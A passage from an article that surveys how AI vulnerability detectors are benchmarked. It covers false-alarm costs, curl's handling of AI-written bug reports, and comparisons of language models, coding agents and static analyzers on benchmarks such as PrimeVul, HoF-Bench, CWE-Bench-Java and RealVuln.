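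The organizers used real open-source projects, such as the encryption library OpenSSL and the Java logging library Log4j. According to *PatchIsland* (2026), experts wrote the inserted flaws by hand to resemble real ones, and teams also earned points for real flaws that the organizers had not inserted. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026) reports that the Java flaws it took from the challenge often spanned several files and required knowledge of how the project worked. This makes them a harder test than flaws within a single function.

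*All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Woodcock and colleagues, 2025) reports that the fourth-placed team's system found 28 vulnerabilities and patched 14 of them. Six of the 28 were real, previously unknown flaws, and the organizers had presumably inserted the other 22.

The organizers know how many flaws they inserted, so they can use the 22 inserted flaws to calculate a detection rate, but that rate applies only to flaws that their experts thought of. The six real flaws show that the system could also find mistakes that nobody had designed for a test, though nobody knows how many others it missed. They also show that the projects already contained flaws, so a report that matches no inserted flaw isn't necessarily a false alarm.

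Remembering the original code may help a model more with inserted flaws than with real ones. OpenSSL and Log4j are widely used, so a model may have seen their code many times in training. It could notice that the test version differs from the code it remembers, then flag the difference and restore the original without working out why the change is dangerous. Neither shortcut works for an undiscovered flaw in the original code.

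The competition used OSS-Fuzz, so its results, like CyberGym's, don't show how much the language models understood from reading the code. *SoK* (2026), an analysis of the whole competition, credits the teams with technical advances but describes a "persistent gap between technique capability and system reliability".

### From artificial programs to real projects

Some tests use entirely artificial programs, and good results on them may not carry over to real projects. LLMxCPG was 81% accurate on the artificial programs in FormAI, but 63% on a sample from ReposVul, a dataset of real projects, and 60% on 57 CVEs from early 2025.

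This gap can't be attributed entirely to unrealistic flaws. Lekssays and colleagues had trained the system on other FormAI programs but not on ReposVul. The safe FormAI samples are also separate programs rather than patched versions of the vulnerable ones, which makes safe and vulnerable samples easier to tell apart. Accuracy was 73% on PrimeVul, which was in the training data and did include patched versions.

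SecLLMHolmes shows a similar gap between handwritten and real code. With its best prompts, GPT-4 judged 43 of the 48 handwritten programs correctly, but it and the other models made many mistakes on the real CVEs and often flagged the patched versions as vulnerable. The simplest handwritten programs have fewer than 30 lines, while the real samples have 117 to 757, even after the researchers removed unrelated functions. Length alone could explain much of the gap.

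Lbath (2026), in *Toward Scalable Automated Repository-Level Datasets for Software Vulnerability Detection*, proposes having AI agents insert flaws into entire real projects. The agents would check that each project still builds and passes its tests, and supply proof that the flaw can be triggered. This could provide many new flaws with reliable labels, including some that involve several files. The paper is a two-page plan for doctoral research and has no results yet.

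The plan's main difficulty is making the flaws realistic. If one system writes thousands of flaws, they may share stylistic patterns, and a detector trained on them could learn those patterns instead of what makes code vulnerable. Lbath plans to have one agent reject changes that look artificial and to have experts judge a sample. Lbath also plans to test the trained detectors on separate benchmarks where possible, which would show whether they also detect flaws from other sources.

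## False alarms and the cost of checking them

Many of the tests described so far use about as many vulnerable samples as safe ones. But vulnerable functions are rare in real software, so a detector that does well in a balanced test can still produce mostly false alarms. Someone also has to check every report, including the correct ones.

### When flaws are rare

Suppose a program has 100,000 functions and 100 of them contain a flaw. A detector with a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5% finds 80 of the flaws, but it also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 safe functions. Its precision is 80 / (80 + 4,995), or 1.6%, so a developer would have to check about 63 reports for each real flaw it finds.

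In a balanced test with 100 vulnerable and 100 safe functions, the same detector would produce 80 correct reports and five false alarms, a precision of 94%. If p is the share of functions that are vulnerable, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

precision = pD / (pD + (1 − p)F)

When p is very small, precision is low unless F is very small too:

| False-alarm rate | Correct reports | False alarms | Precision in the program | Precision in a balanced test |
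|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% | 94.1% |
| 0.5% | 80 | about 500 | 13.8% | 99.4% |
| 0.08% | 80 | about 80 | 50% | 99.9% |

A small balanced test can't distinguish the detectors in the last two rows. With 100 safe functions, both would usually raise no false alarms, although one would be far more useful in practice. Accuracy is also a poor measure, because a program that always answered "safe" would be 99.9% accurate on these 100,000 functions, while the detector in the first row would be 95% accurate.

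Recent models had false-alarm rates of 38% to 74% on patched code, but these rates can't be used directly in this formula. Patched functions look much more like flawed code than ordinary functions do, so a model's false-alarm rate may be lower on a whole program, but paired tests don't measure how much lower.

Checking reports can cost far more than producing them. In the slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg, curl's lead developer, quotes an estimate from Contrast Security, which sells security tools. An AI scan of an application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Checking them all at 30 minutes each would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan. Checking may take longer than that, since Stenberg says it takes "hours to days per issue" for curl.

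### PrimeVul's cap on false alarms

Ding and colleagues argue that F1 is a poor guide when vulnerabilities are rare, because it doesn't reflect how much developers need to avoid false alarms. They designed a different measure for PrimeVul, the Vulnerability Detection Score. It relies on the fact that a fine-tuned detector normally gives each function a number and flags the function if the number is above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but causes the detector to miss more flaws. The score works as follows:

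1. Set the threshold so that the detector flags at most 0.5% of the safe functions.
2. Calculate the share of vulnerable functions that it misses at that threshold.

A lower score is better. PrimeVul's test set has 25,216 safe functions, so a detector may raise at most 126 false alarms while it looks for 695 vulnerable functions. These are the results in percent for the five open models, each trained and tested on the same dataset:

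| Model | F1 on BigVul | Flaws missed under the cap, BigVul | Flaws missed under the cap, PrimeVul |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | 64.9 | 77.3 | 89.9 |
| CodeBERT | 62.9 | 81.8 | 88.8 |
| UniXcoder | 65.5 | 62.3 | 89.2 |
| StarCoder2 | 68.3 | 69.1 | 89.6 |
| CodeGen2.5 | 67.3 | 61.7 | 91.5 |

CodeBERT was about 96% accurate on BigVul, but under the cap on false alarms it missed more than four-fifths of the flaws. The cap also changes the ranking. StarCoder2 had the best F1 on BigVul, but UniXcoder and CodeGen2.5 missed fewer flaws under the cap. When Ding and colleagues gave vulnerable examples more weight in UniXcoder's training, its F1 on PrimeVul rose, but under the cap it still missed about 90% of the flaws.

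Detectors of this kind may learn little beyond surface cues. *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics* (2025) compares language models with a simple classifier that uses only code metrics, such as a function's size and complexity. On a benchmark with few vulnerable functions, a fine-tuned UniXcoder had the best F1 score, at 20.7%, but the simple classifier reached 20.3%. General-purpose language models did worse than both. Random guessing would score about 4%.

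Ding and colleagues chose the 0.5% cap, and users can change it. Even 0.5% allows many false alarms in a large program. A detector that found 11% of the flaws at that false-alarm rate, as CodeBERT did on PrimeVul, would produce 11 correct reports and about 500 false alarms on the 100,000 functions above.

The score also needs a threshold that researchers can adjust. A chat model that answers only "vulnerable" or "safe" doesn't have one, and neither does an agent that searches a project and writes reports. Wrong "safe" labels can also distort the score. If 126 of the 25,216 functions PrimeVul labels safe contained unrecorded flaws, a perfect detector would use up its whole allowance of false alarms by flagging them.

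### Reports that match no record

A "safe" label usually means only that nobody has reported a flaw, so a report of a real but unrecorded flaw counts as a false alarm. Researchers can use a CVE corpus to confirm that a report matches a known flaw, but not to prove that a report is wrong.

Suppose a tool makes 100 reports about a project. Twenty match recorded CVEs, 30 describe real flaws that nobody has recorded, and 50 are wrong. Its true precision is 50%, but the result depends on how the researchers treat the 80 reports that match no record:

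| Treatment of unmatched reports | Result in this example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as false | Precision of 20% | The tool loses credit for finding new flaws |
| Leave them unjudged | 20 known flaws found, precision unknown | A careful tool and a careless one can get the same score |
| Try to reproduce each flaw by running the code | Precision between 20% and 50% | Some flaws are hard to trigger or cause no visible failure |
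| Ask experts | Precision near 50%, if the experts are right | Experts are slow and sometimes disagree |

In their comparison of public and private code, Dozono and colleagues counted reports that matched no recorded flaw as false. This method takes little effort and gives a definite number, but the number becomes less reliable as models improve, because a better model will find more unrecorded flaws and each one will lower its measured precision.

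Running the code gives strong evidence that a program misbehaves, and CyberGym scores every attempt this way. However, running the code can't show whether the misbehavior matters for security. Experts can judge that, but they need time, and the audits of BigVul showed that they don't always agree.

### HoF-Bench

*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, July 2026) left unmatched findings unjudged and reported how many findings a person would have to review. The benchmark is named after the "Hall of Fame" in which AISLE lists the flaws its AI system has found. All the researchers worked for AISLE or were affiliated with it.

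AISLE's list had 287 CVEs in 78 projects. The researchers kept projects with at least five of these CVEs, and only flaws that they could confirm in a single version of each project. That left 95 CVEs in eight projects, including OpenSSL, curl and the Apache web server. Of these, 45 are in C, 26 in PHP and 24 in JavaScript. The test has five steps:

1. Give the model a project that contains the flaw and name between one and seven files to examine, including the flawed one.
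2. In half of the runs, have a model first write a short briefing on what the code does and where outside data enters it.
3. Have the model under test report up to five flaws.
4. Review each finding three times, then make a final decision on whether to keep it.
5. Have a larger model, GPT-5.6 terra, compare the remaining findings with the CVE.

A finding counts only if it identifies the same code path, root cause, conditions for an attack and consequences as the CVE, so reporting the right kind of flaw in the right file isn't enough. The judge doesn't know which model wrote the finding.

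The researchers tested ten inexpensive models, five with open weights and five from the cheaper ranges of OpenAI and Google. Each model made four passes over all 95 CVEs with the briefing and four without it, for a total of 7,600 runs. These are the numbers of CVEs that each model found at least once in four passes:

| Model | With briefing | Without briefing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 luna | 65 | 65 |
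| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 58 | 57 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 56 | 53 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 52 | 48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 50 | 49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47 | 42 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 46 | 47 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 40 | 40 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 38 | 36 |

The best result, 65 of 95, is a detection rate of 68%, with a 95% interval from 59% to 77%. The differences among the top few models could therefore be due to chance.

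Every model found more CVEs when the scan was repeated, with four passes finding about 12 to 20 more than one. Of the CVEs a model found at all, 62% were missed in at least one of the four identical passes. A test that runs each model once will therefore understate what the models can find, and may rank similar models in the wrong order.

Using different models helped slightly more than repeating the best one. One pass from each of the four leading models would find 68 CVEs on average. Twelve passes split among three cheap models found 70 CVEs for $66, while four passes of GPT-5.6 luna found 65 for $128.

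To estimate the work for reviewers, the researchers merged findings that described the same problem and divided the total by the number of CVEs found. Without the briefing, the models produced 1,664 findings and found the CVE in 493 of 950 combinations of model and flaw, or 3.4 findings per CVE found. With the briefing, they produced 2,088 findings and found the CVE in 514 combinations, or 4.1 findings per CVE found. The briefing therefore added about 20 findings to review for each extra CVE found, and the gain of 21 may be due to chance.

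If all the unmatched findings were wrong, precision would be between 25% and 30%. It would be higher if some of them described real flaws, which is plausible in projects where AISLE has found so many. Simecek and colleagues counted findings only across all four passes, so their figures don't show how much review work each additional pass creates.

The figures of 3.4 and 4.1 also depend on the choice of files. Every task used files that contained a known flaw, but most files in a whole project would not. With the briefing, each model produced about 1.7 findings per task besides the CVE. If the models did the same on files without a known flaw, and only one set of files in 20 contained such a flaw, a reviewer would have to check about 60 findings for each CVE.

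Difficulty varied greatly with programming language. The median model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript, 63% in PHP and 31% in C. The pattern was the same among the 37 flaws in checking users' identity or permissions, so the type of flaw doesn't explain it. On average, 8.1 of the ten models found each of these flaws in JavaScript, compared with 3.0 in C. Simecek and colleagues suggest that the C flaws depend more on code outside the files under examination. Most vulnerability datasets consist of C and C++ code, so results from them may underestimate how well models do on web applications.

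Since an AI system had already found every flaw in the benchmark, flaws that AI systems tend to miss are probably underrepresented. The scanner in the test also follows a design AISLE published earlier, which may favor the same kinds of flaw. A 68% detection rate here doesn't imply that the model would find 68% of the flaws people find.

Simecek and colleagues acknowledge that the CVEs are public, so the models may have trained on them. They did not have people audit the judge's decisions, and the judge comes from the same company as the best-scoring model. AISLE also has a commercial interest in showing that cheap models can do well. The researchers have released the data and raw results, so others can check the scoring.

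### Invented reports and the end of curl's bounty

HoF-Bench counts the findings that someone would have to review but doesn't measure the work of reviewing them. Stenberg has described that work at curl in unusual detail. In April 2019, curl started a bounty program that paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg's *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). Curl's developers had confirmed more than 15% of the reports in earlier years, but they confirmed less than 5% in 2025.

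Many of the new reports came from AI tools and described flaws that didn't exist. Stenberg's slides show one in which the supposedly flawed function, the crash and the debugging log were all invented. It looked like careful work, so someone had to check its details against the code.

According to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025), the team at the time had seven experienced developers and received three or four reports a week. Assessing a report took anywhere from hours to several days and usually involved more than one developer, though they could dismiss most reports quickly. At that rate, with fewer than 5% of reports confirmed, the team would have found a real vulnerability less than once a month.

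Curl stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026. Stenberg suspected that the money was attracting bad reports. But other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Node, had seen the number of reports stay flat or fall slightly over the previous year, so money alone can't explain why curl had so many.

### Better reports and more work

In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Stenberg reported that invented reports were no longer a problem. The confirmation rate was back to 15–16%, and a much larger share of the unconfirmed reports described real bugs that weren't vulnerabilities. Reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025, and nearly all were written with AI.

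The end of the bounty may have discouraged careless reporters, but better AI tools probably played a larger part. Stenberg asked other developers on social media whether they had seen the same trend, and people from more than 20 projects, including Firefox, Django and the Linux kernel, said they had. Curl's decision to end its bounty can't explain changes in those projects. But the poll was informal, and developers struggling with reports may have been more likely to answer.

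Higher precision did not reduce the team's work, although a test that measured only precision would have recorded a threefold improvement. By May, curl was receiving more than one report a day (Stenberg, *The pressure*, 2026). At seven reports a week and a 15% confirmation rate, the team would confirm about one vulnerability and reject six reports. In 2025, at half that volume, it would have rejected three or four a week.

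Correct reports also take more work than false ones. For each confirmed vulnerability, the developers write a fix, work out when the flaw entered the code, and publish an advisory. The project refused all vulnerability reports in July to give its developers a rest, as Stenberg had announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026). In late October, the project received about ten reports a day for several days, and Stenberg spent most of a week on them, according to *Daniel's week* (24 October 2026).

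These reports were mostly accurate about the code. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg calls them "typically accurate and correct", though far too long, and says they often include a working demonstration of the problem. But AI tools are still bad at judging whether a bug is a vulnerability and how severe it is, and Stenberg says human reporters have the same difficulty.

### Forty-five findings from Anthropic's scanner

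On November 5, 2026, curl received an email listing 45 vulnerabilities from OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that searches important open-source projects for flaws. One of curl's developers had signed the project up. The scanner rated one of the 45 as medium severity and the others as low. It also listed 23 ordinary bugs, which the developers had not yet assessed when Stenberg published the results on November 18. The developers' verdicts on the 45 were:

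| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability of low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The last finding had the problem backwards. Its proposed change would have introduced the vulnerability that it warned about.

The scanner's precision was 11% if only vulnerabilities count, but 91% if any real bug counts. Earlier in the year, about 43% of the vulnerability reports that curl received described ordinary bugs. Stenberg concluded that the scanner's reports were high quality but that it was "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities".

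The 11% also reflects curl's new, higher threshold for low-severity flaws and the timing of the scan. Other AI systems had already searched the code, and the more serious flaws they found were gone.

The 11% is far below the 94.2% of Anthropic's reviewed findings that outside firms confirmed. If the firms were mainly checking whether a flaw was real, curl's 91% is the closer comparison. The samples also differ, since even the scanner rated nearly all of the curl findings as minor.

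The 36 ordinary bugs are largely evidence that the scanner understood the code. It found places where the program did something wrong and supplied code to reproduce the problems. As with Mythos and the Temporal flaw, the mistake was in judging how much harm an attacker could do.

### Three costs of checking

Precision is meant to capture the effort of rejecting false reports. A report that names a nonexistent function can be quick to reject, but one that misreads real code may take hours. Working demonstrations have made checking reports easier, because a developer can run them. They also make it harder for a model to submit an imagined flaw.

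Deciding whether a real bug is a vulnerability can take much longer. In *a CVE dispute* (2026), Stenberg describes a bug in how curl checked the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. A certificate for `*.example.com` covers names such as `www.example.com`. Some versions of curl also accepted it for `.example.com`, with nothing before the dot.

The bug was real, and the developers fixed it on December 8, 2025. But the internet's naming system doesn't allow names that start with a dot, so an attack would need a very unusual setup and probably someone with access to the victim's machine. The developers decided the risk was too small for a CVE. The person who reported the bug appealed in February to MITRE, the organization that runs the CVE Program. MITRE asked curl to explain its decision again in May and June, and ruled in curl's favor on June 24, more than six months after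 the fix.

Even experts who know the code well can change their minds. In April, Stenberg confirmed a vulnerability and withdrew the decision the same afternoon, as *Daniel's week* (18 April 2026) records. If a benchmark had copied curl's label before he withdrew it, a model could have lost a point for giving the developers' final answer.

Developers can't avoid these decisions by ignoring minor flaws. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg explains that if the curl project refuses to assign a CVE to an actual vulnerability, someone else can. Developers also can't accept every report to save time, because each new CVE leads security teams to check and update many of the about 30 billion copies of curl on devices. Stenberg complains that AI tools try combinations of options that nobody is likely to use, then report any unexpected result as a vulnerability.

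Since October 26, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public. *Scrutinize our assessments* (Stenberg, 2026) explains that developers label each report as awaiting assessment, not a vulnerability, low severity, or medium severity. Anyone can argue for a different verdict. Historical datasets rarely contain reports that experts considered and rejected, so these records could help researchers test whether models can tell bugs from vulnerabilities. Because the records are public, they may also end up in training data.

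The third problem is duplicate reports, which have become more common because many people now run similar tools on the same code. A duplicate that correctly describes a real vulnerability doesn't lower a tool's precision, but it gives the developers nothing new. They still have to read it closely enough to recognize the flaw, and two reports hundreds of lines long may describe the same flaw in different ways.

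In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026), Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for the Go programming language, argues that outside reports have lost much of their value. He points out that developers can run the same models themselves, and that the hard part is now working out which findings are real. Most benchmarks give a model full credit for finding a flaw, no matter how many others have already reported it. HoF-Bench merges duplicates from one model's repeated passes, but it doesn't measure the work created when ten people send the same finding to the same developer.

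## Comparison with static analyzers

A static analyzer applies rules to a program without running it. Unlike a language model, it has no training data that could contain a CVE, so its results on the same code give some idea of how hard the flaws are to find without having memorized them.

### Tracing data through a program

The simplest analyzers look for patterns in the text. Flawfinder, for instance, mainly flags calls to C functions that have caused vulnerabilities before. More advanced ones, such as GitHub's CodeQL, follow data through the program. Take these lines of Java from an imaginary website:

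```
String name = request.getParameter("file");
File wanted = new File(folder, name);
return new FileInputStream(wanted);
```

The first line reads a file name that a visitor has sent, and the last line opens the file. Nothing keeps the visitor inside the intended folder, so this is a path traversal flaw. An analyzer finds it as follows:

1. Build a graph of the program that shows where each piece of data can go.
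2. Mark the sources, where untrusted data enters, and the sinks, where such data could do harm. Here `getParameter` is a source and `FileInputStream` is a sink.
3. Mark the sanitizers, which make the data safe. A check that the file is inside the folder would be one.
4. Report every path from a source to a sink that doesn't pass through a sanitizer.

Renaming the variable `name` would not change the analyzer's result. Adding the check would remove the warning, as long as the analyzer's rules classify the check as a sanitizer. Within the limits of those rules, the result depends on what the code does.

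A static analyzer's usual weak point is its list of sources and sinks, which people mostly write by hand. *IRIS* (Li, Dutta and Naik, 2024) gives an example from cron-utils, a Java library that reads schedules. If a user enters an invalid schedule, the library puts the user's text into an error message, then passes the message to a function that can run parts of it as code (CVE-2021-41269). CodeQL can follow data along this kind of path. Its lists covered more than 360 Java library modules but lacked entries needed to detect this flaw, so CodeQL reported nothing.

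### Analyzers as a check on memory

If a model does worse on newer or private flaws and an analyzer doesn't, memory becomes a more likely explanation for the model's drop. But the analyzer's rules may also come from past CVEs. This is true to a small degree of Flawfinder, which focuses on functions with a history of causing flaws. It is much more true of KNighter, a research system that has a language model write new rules from fix commits, so it could easily "find" the flaws those commits repaired. Researchers can read an open-source analyzer's rules or use a version from before the test flaws became public, but they can't do either with a commercial model's training data.

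An analyzer that finds almost nothing is also useless as a check, because its score can hardly fall. Semgrep, a popular rule-based analyzer, detected almost none of the Linux flaws in CWE-Trace.

### The record on real CVEs

*An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers* (Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner, 2022) tested five free analyzers and one commercial one on 192 CVEs in C programs. The tools missed between 47% and 80% of the flaws, with the lower figure coming from the most generous scoring rule. Combining tools reduced the share missed to between 30% and 69%, but increased the share of functions flagged by about 15 percentage points.

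*Comparison and Evaluation on Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools for Java* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested seven free tools, including CodeQL and Semgrep, on 165 CVEs from 165 Java programs. It reports a detection rate of 12.7% for the tools, and all seven together still missed 70.9% of the vulnerabilities. The tools often had rules for the kinds of flaw they missed, so missing rules explain only part of the failure.

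A single detection rate for static analysis means little because results depend on the code and bugs tested. Both teams point out that analyzers do much better on artificial programs. Lipp and colleagues cite an earlier test in which Meta's analyzer Infer found 79% of the flaws in a collection of artificial programs. NIST's *Static Analysis Tool Exposition (SATE) VI report* (2023), on tests run between 2018 and 2023, also found that results varied widely with the code and the kind of bug.

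### CodeQL guided by a language model

Li, Dutta and Naik built CWE-Bench-Java to test analyzers on whole projects. It contains 120 Java projects with one known vulnerability each: 55 path traversal flaws, 31 cross-site scripting flaws (where a website passes an attacker's script to other visitors), 21 code injection flaws and 13 command injection flaws. The projects average 300,000 lines of code. The researchers started with 1,065 CVEs and kept only those with a confirmed fix, a project they could build, and a category and location they had checked by hand.

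Their system, IRIS, uses a language model for the parts of the job that CodeQL does badly:

1. CodeQL lists the outside library functions that the project calls, and the public functions through which other programs can pass it data.
2. The model labels the sources and sinks for one kind of weakness.
3. CodeQL traces the paths between them.
4. The model reads the code around the two ends of each path, with a summary of the steps in between, and rejects paths that look harmless.

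In the cron-utils example, CodeQL found eight paths with the model's labels. The model rejected five and kept the real flaw.

A vulnerability counted as found if any reported path passed through the code that the fix changed. These are some of the results:

| System | Flaws found (of 120) | Average share of reports counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL alone | 27 | 90.0% |
| IRIS with GPT-4 | 55 | 84.8% |
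| IRIS with Llama 3 70B | 54 | 91.0% |
| IRIS with DeepSeekCoder 7B | 52 | 95.4% |
| IRIS with GPT-3.5 | 47 | 90.4% |

Among the other analyzers, Snyk found 23 flaws, SpotBugs four and Infer none.

The shares of wrong reports are upper limits, since a real flaw with no CVE counts as an error. Li, Dutta and Naik read 50 of the GPT-4 version's reports and judged that 27 showed a "potential attack surface", which would put the share of wrong reports at 46%. The true share could well be higher, because a potential attack surface is a looser standard than a confirmed vulnerability.

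Most of the gain came from the model's labels. The system found 36 flaws with GPT-4's sources and CodeQL's sinks, 24 with CodeQL's sources and GPT-4's sinks, and 55 only when both sets of labels came from GPT-4.

IRIS relies by design on the model's memory of what common library functions do, knowledge that CodeQL's makers write into its lists by hand. This kind of memory is legitimate and would help with new flaws too. But the 120 CVEs are public, so GPT-4 may also have labelled some functions correctly because it had seen advisories about them. The experiment can't separate these two effects. IRIS also found four previously unknown flaws in current versions of 30 projects, and CodeQL alone found none of them, so memory of advisories doesn't explain all of the gain.

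The IRIS website now lists 213 vulnerabilities in 49 categories. *QLCoder* (2025) describes a system in which the model writes entire CodeQL queries, and *Less Is More* (2026) gives that system's success rate on CWE-Bench-Java as 53.4%. *QLCoder* reports that IRIS was usable on only 24 of 65 CVEs from 2025. IRIS supported 11 kinds of weakness at the time, and some of its queries ran out of memory. Its results on four chosen flaw types are therefore weak evidence of how it would do on a typical year's CVEs.

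### Coding agents against analyzers

Coding agents, which can search a project and run commands, have since overtaken both CodeQL and IRIS. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, tested two of them on 265 known flaws of eight kinds. The agents had no internet access, and the researchers chose analyzer rules that matched the eight kinds. Adding up the results for each kind gives these totals:

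| Tool | C and C++ flaws found | Precision | Java flaws found | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65 of 110 | 27% | 127 of 155 | 33% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 66 of 110 | 40% | 99 of 155 | 52% |
| CodeQL | 15 of 110 | 1% | 22 of 155 | 10% |
| SpotBugs | not tested | not tested | 23 of 155 | 2% |
| Semgrep | 0 of 110 | 0% | 7 of 105 | 0.3% |
| Clang Static Analyzer | 0 of 110 | 0% | not tested | not tested |
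| IRIS, GPT-5.4 | not tested | not tested | 33 of 105 | 7% |

Precision here counts only reports that involve files with a known flaw. IRIS didn't find more flaws with a newer model. With GPT-4, it had found 43 of the same 105, with slightly lower precision.

An extra experiment shows why CodeQL did so badly. Many large projects have their own functions for reserving and releasing memory, and a tool that doesn't recognize them can't detect unreleased memory. The researchers gave four tools a complete list of these functions and repeated the test on 50 memory leaks. CodeQL's detections rose from 3 to 28, Codex's from 34 to 45 and Claude Code's from 40 to 48. The list cut Claude Code's lead over CodeQL from 74 percentage points to 40. Much of the original gap therefore came from missing information about each project, which an agent can look up.

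The 265 flaws are public, so memory could also have helped the agents. Li, Jiang and colleagues read the agents' logs and found no explicit use of CVE records or patches, but a model can use what it remembers without mentioning it. They also ran the tools on current versions of 24 projects or parts of projects, 21 of them in versions newer than the models' stated training cutoffs. Nobody knows how many flaws this code contains, so this test measures only precision:

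| Tool | Reports judged | Judged correct | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 44 | 35 | 80% |
| Claude Code | 131 | 28 | 21% |
| CodeQL | 829, from about 6,900 | 125 | 15% |

Codex judged the reports, including its own, which would be a serious problem without human review. People reviewed up to five correct and five false reports per tool in each project, including all 44 of Codex's reports. Across all the tools, they agreed with 94% of the judgments they checked.

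CodeQL had the lowest precision of the three but the most correct reports, 125, even though the researchers judged only a sample of its output. More than half of those correct reports came from one project, gpac, where most of CodeQL's warnings were about missing null-pointer checks. A team might prefer CodeQL if it had time to read 829 reports, but would do much better with Codex if it had time for only 44.

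### RealVuln and its traps

In *RealVuln*, Pellew and Raza (2026) compare analyzers, general-purpose models and specialized security systems on the same code. They work for Kolega.Dev, which makes the scanner that ranked first. They disclose this and have published the labels, the scoring code and every scanner's output.

The benchmark has 26 Python projects, about 20,000 lines in total, whose developers made them vulnerable on purpose for teaching or hacking competitions. People labelled 676 vulnerabilities and 120 traps by hand. A trap is code that looks dangerous but is safe. In one, a login function passes a user's text to a database library. This looks like SQL injection, in which the text becomes part of a database command, but the library keeps the two separate.

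A report counts as correct if it names the right file, an acceptable CWE and a line within ten lines of the flaw. The main score is F3, which gives the detection rate nine times as much weight as precision:

F3 = 10 × precision × detection rate / (9 × precision + detection rate)

The paper multiplies F1 and F3 by 100. If a scanner produced nothing for a project, every flaw in that project counts as missed.

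| Scanner | Type | Precision | Detection rate | F1 | F3 | Projects completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolega.Dev | Specialized | 0.388 | 0.809 | 52.4 | 73.0 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General model | 0.785 | 0.498 | 60.9 | 51.7 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General model | 0.774 | 0.491 | 60.1 | 51.0 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | General model | 0.790 | 0.456 | 57.8 | 47.7 | 19 |
| Kimi K2.5 | General model | 0.683 | 0.450 | 54.3 | 46.6 | 24 |
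| GLM-5 | General model | 0.753 | 0.439 | 55.5 | 45.8 | 22 |
| Minimax M2.7 | General model | 0.707 | 0.371 | 48.7 | 39.0 | 22 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | General model | 0.618 | 0.366 | 46.0 | 38.1 | 24 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | General model | 0.748 | 0.352 | 47.9 | 37.2 | 24 |
| Grok 4.20 Reasoning | General model | 0.927 | 0.263 | 41.0 | 28.4 | 24 |
| Grok 3 | General model | 0.837 | 0.197 | 31.9 | 21.3 | 21 |
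| Semgrep | Rule-based | 0.205 | 0.175 | 18.9 | 17.7 | 25 |
| Snyk Code | Rule-based | 0.282 | 0.167 | 21.0 | 17.4 | 25 |
| SecLab Taskflow Agent | Specialized | 0.605 | 0.077 | 13.7 | 8.4 | 26 |
| SonarQube | Rule-based | 0.611 | 0.065 | 11.8 | 7.1 | 26 |

Pellew and Raza describe three tiers, with specialized systems on top, general models in the middle and rule-based tools at the bottom. Their results support only the gap between general models and rule-based tools. One of the two specialized systems, GitHub's SecLab agent, came second to last. The other, Kolega.Dev, came first by F3 but would be sixth by F1.

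The choice determines how much extra checking is acceptable. The published rates imply that Sonnet 4.6 made about 430 reports and found about 340 flaws, while Kolega.Dev made about 1,410 reports and found about 550. A reviewer would need to check nearly 1,000 more reports to find about 210 more flaws. That may be worthwhile in code with a flaw every 30 lines, but flaws are far rarer in ordinary software, where the same scanner's precision would probably be much lower.

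The density of flaws also makes the matching rule easy to satisfy. With a margin of ten lines on each side, each vulnerability covers at least 21 lines. The 676 vulnerabilities would cover about 70% of the code if none of these stretches overlapped. Some surely do, but a scanner could still match many flaws by reporting a rough location and a common CWE.

The traps are safe code that looks dangerous, so they test whether a scanner relies on surface cues. Pellew and Raza argue that they also reduce the problem of contamination, because remembering that a file is vulnerable doesn't help a model avoid flagging the safe code in it. This argument holds only if the model's memory is vague. The projects are public, and written walkthroughs of the flaws are one source for the labels. A model that had memorized a walkthrough could list exactly the right flaws and flag none of the traps. Unlike the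 patched code in vulnerable–patched pairs, the traps are separate pieces of code rather than repaired versions of the flaws.

The published scores also don't show how often each scanner flagged a trap. Precision counts flagged traps together with all other reports that match no label. Kolega.Dev had about 860 of these errors, of which at most 120 could be traps.

Pellew and Raza add that people wrote the projects before AI-written code was common. This rules out a model being tested on code that it wrote, but not on code that it saw in training. Rule-based tools can't have memorized anything, but comparing models with them doesn't show whether the models relied on memory. General models found 95% of the SQL injection flaws and rule-based tools found 32%, but either better analysis or familiarity with teaching examples could produce such a gap.

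### Findings confirmed by running code

*OpenAnt* avoids old benchmarks because of contamination and looks for flaws in current software instead. Korda and Evron (2026), in *OpenAnt*, describe the system, which their company, Knostic, released as open source in June. It combines conventional program analysis with Claude models, and each stage narrows the search:

| Stage | What remains, across eight projects |
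|---|---|
| Extract all functions | 64,132 |
| Keep functions that outside input can reach | 2,281 |
| Have a model keep those that seem open to attack | 586 |
| Have a model look for vulnerabilities | 376 |
| Have a model try to work out an attack, under realistic limits | 190 |
| Have a model write a test and run it in isolation | 144 |

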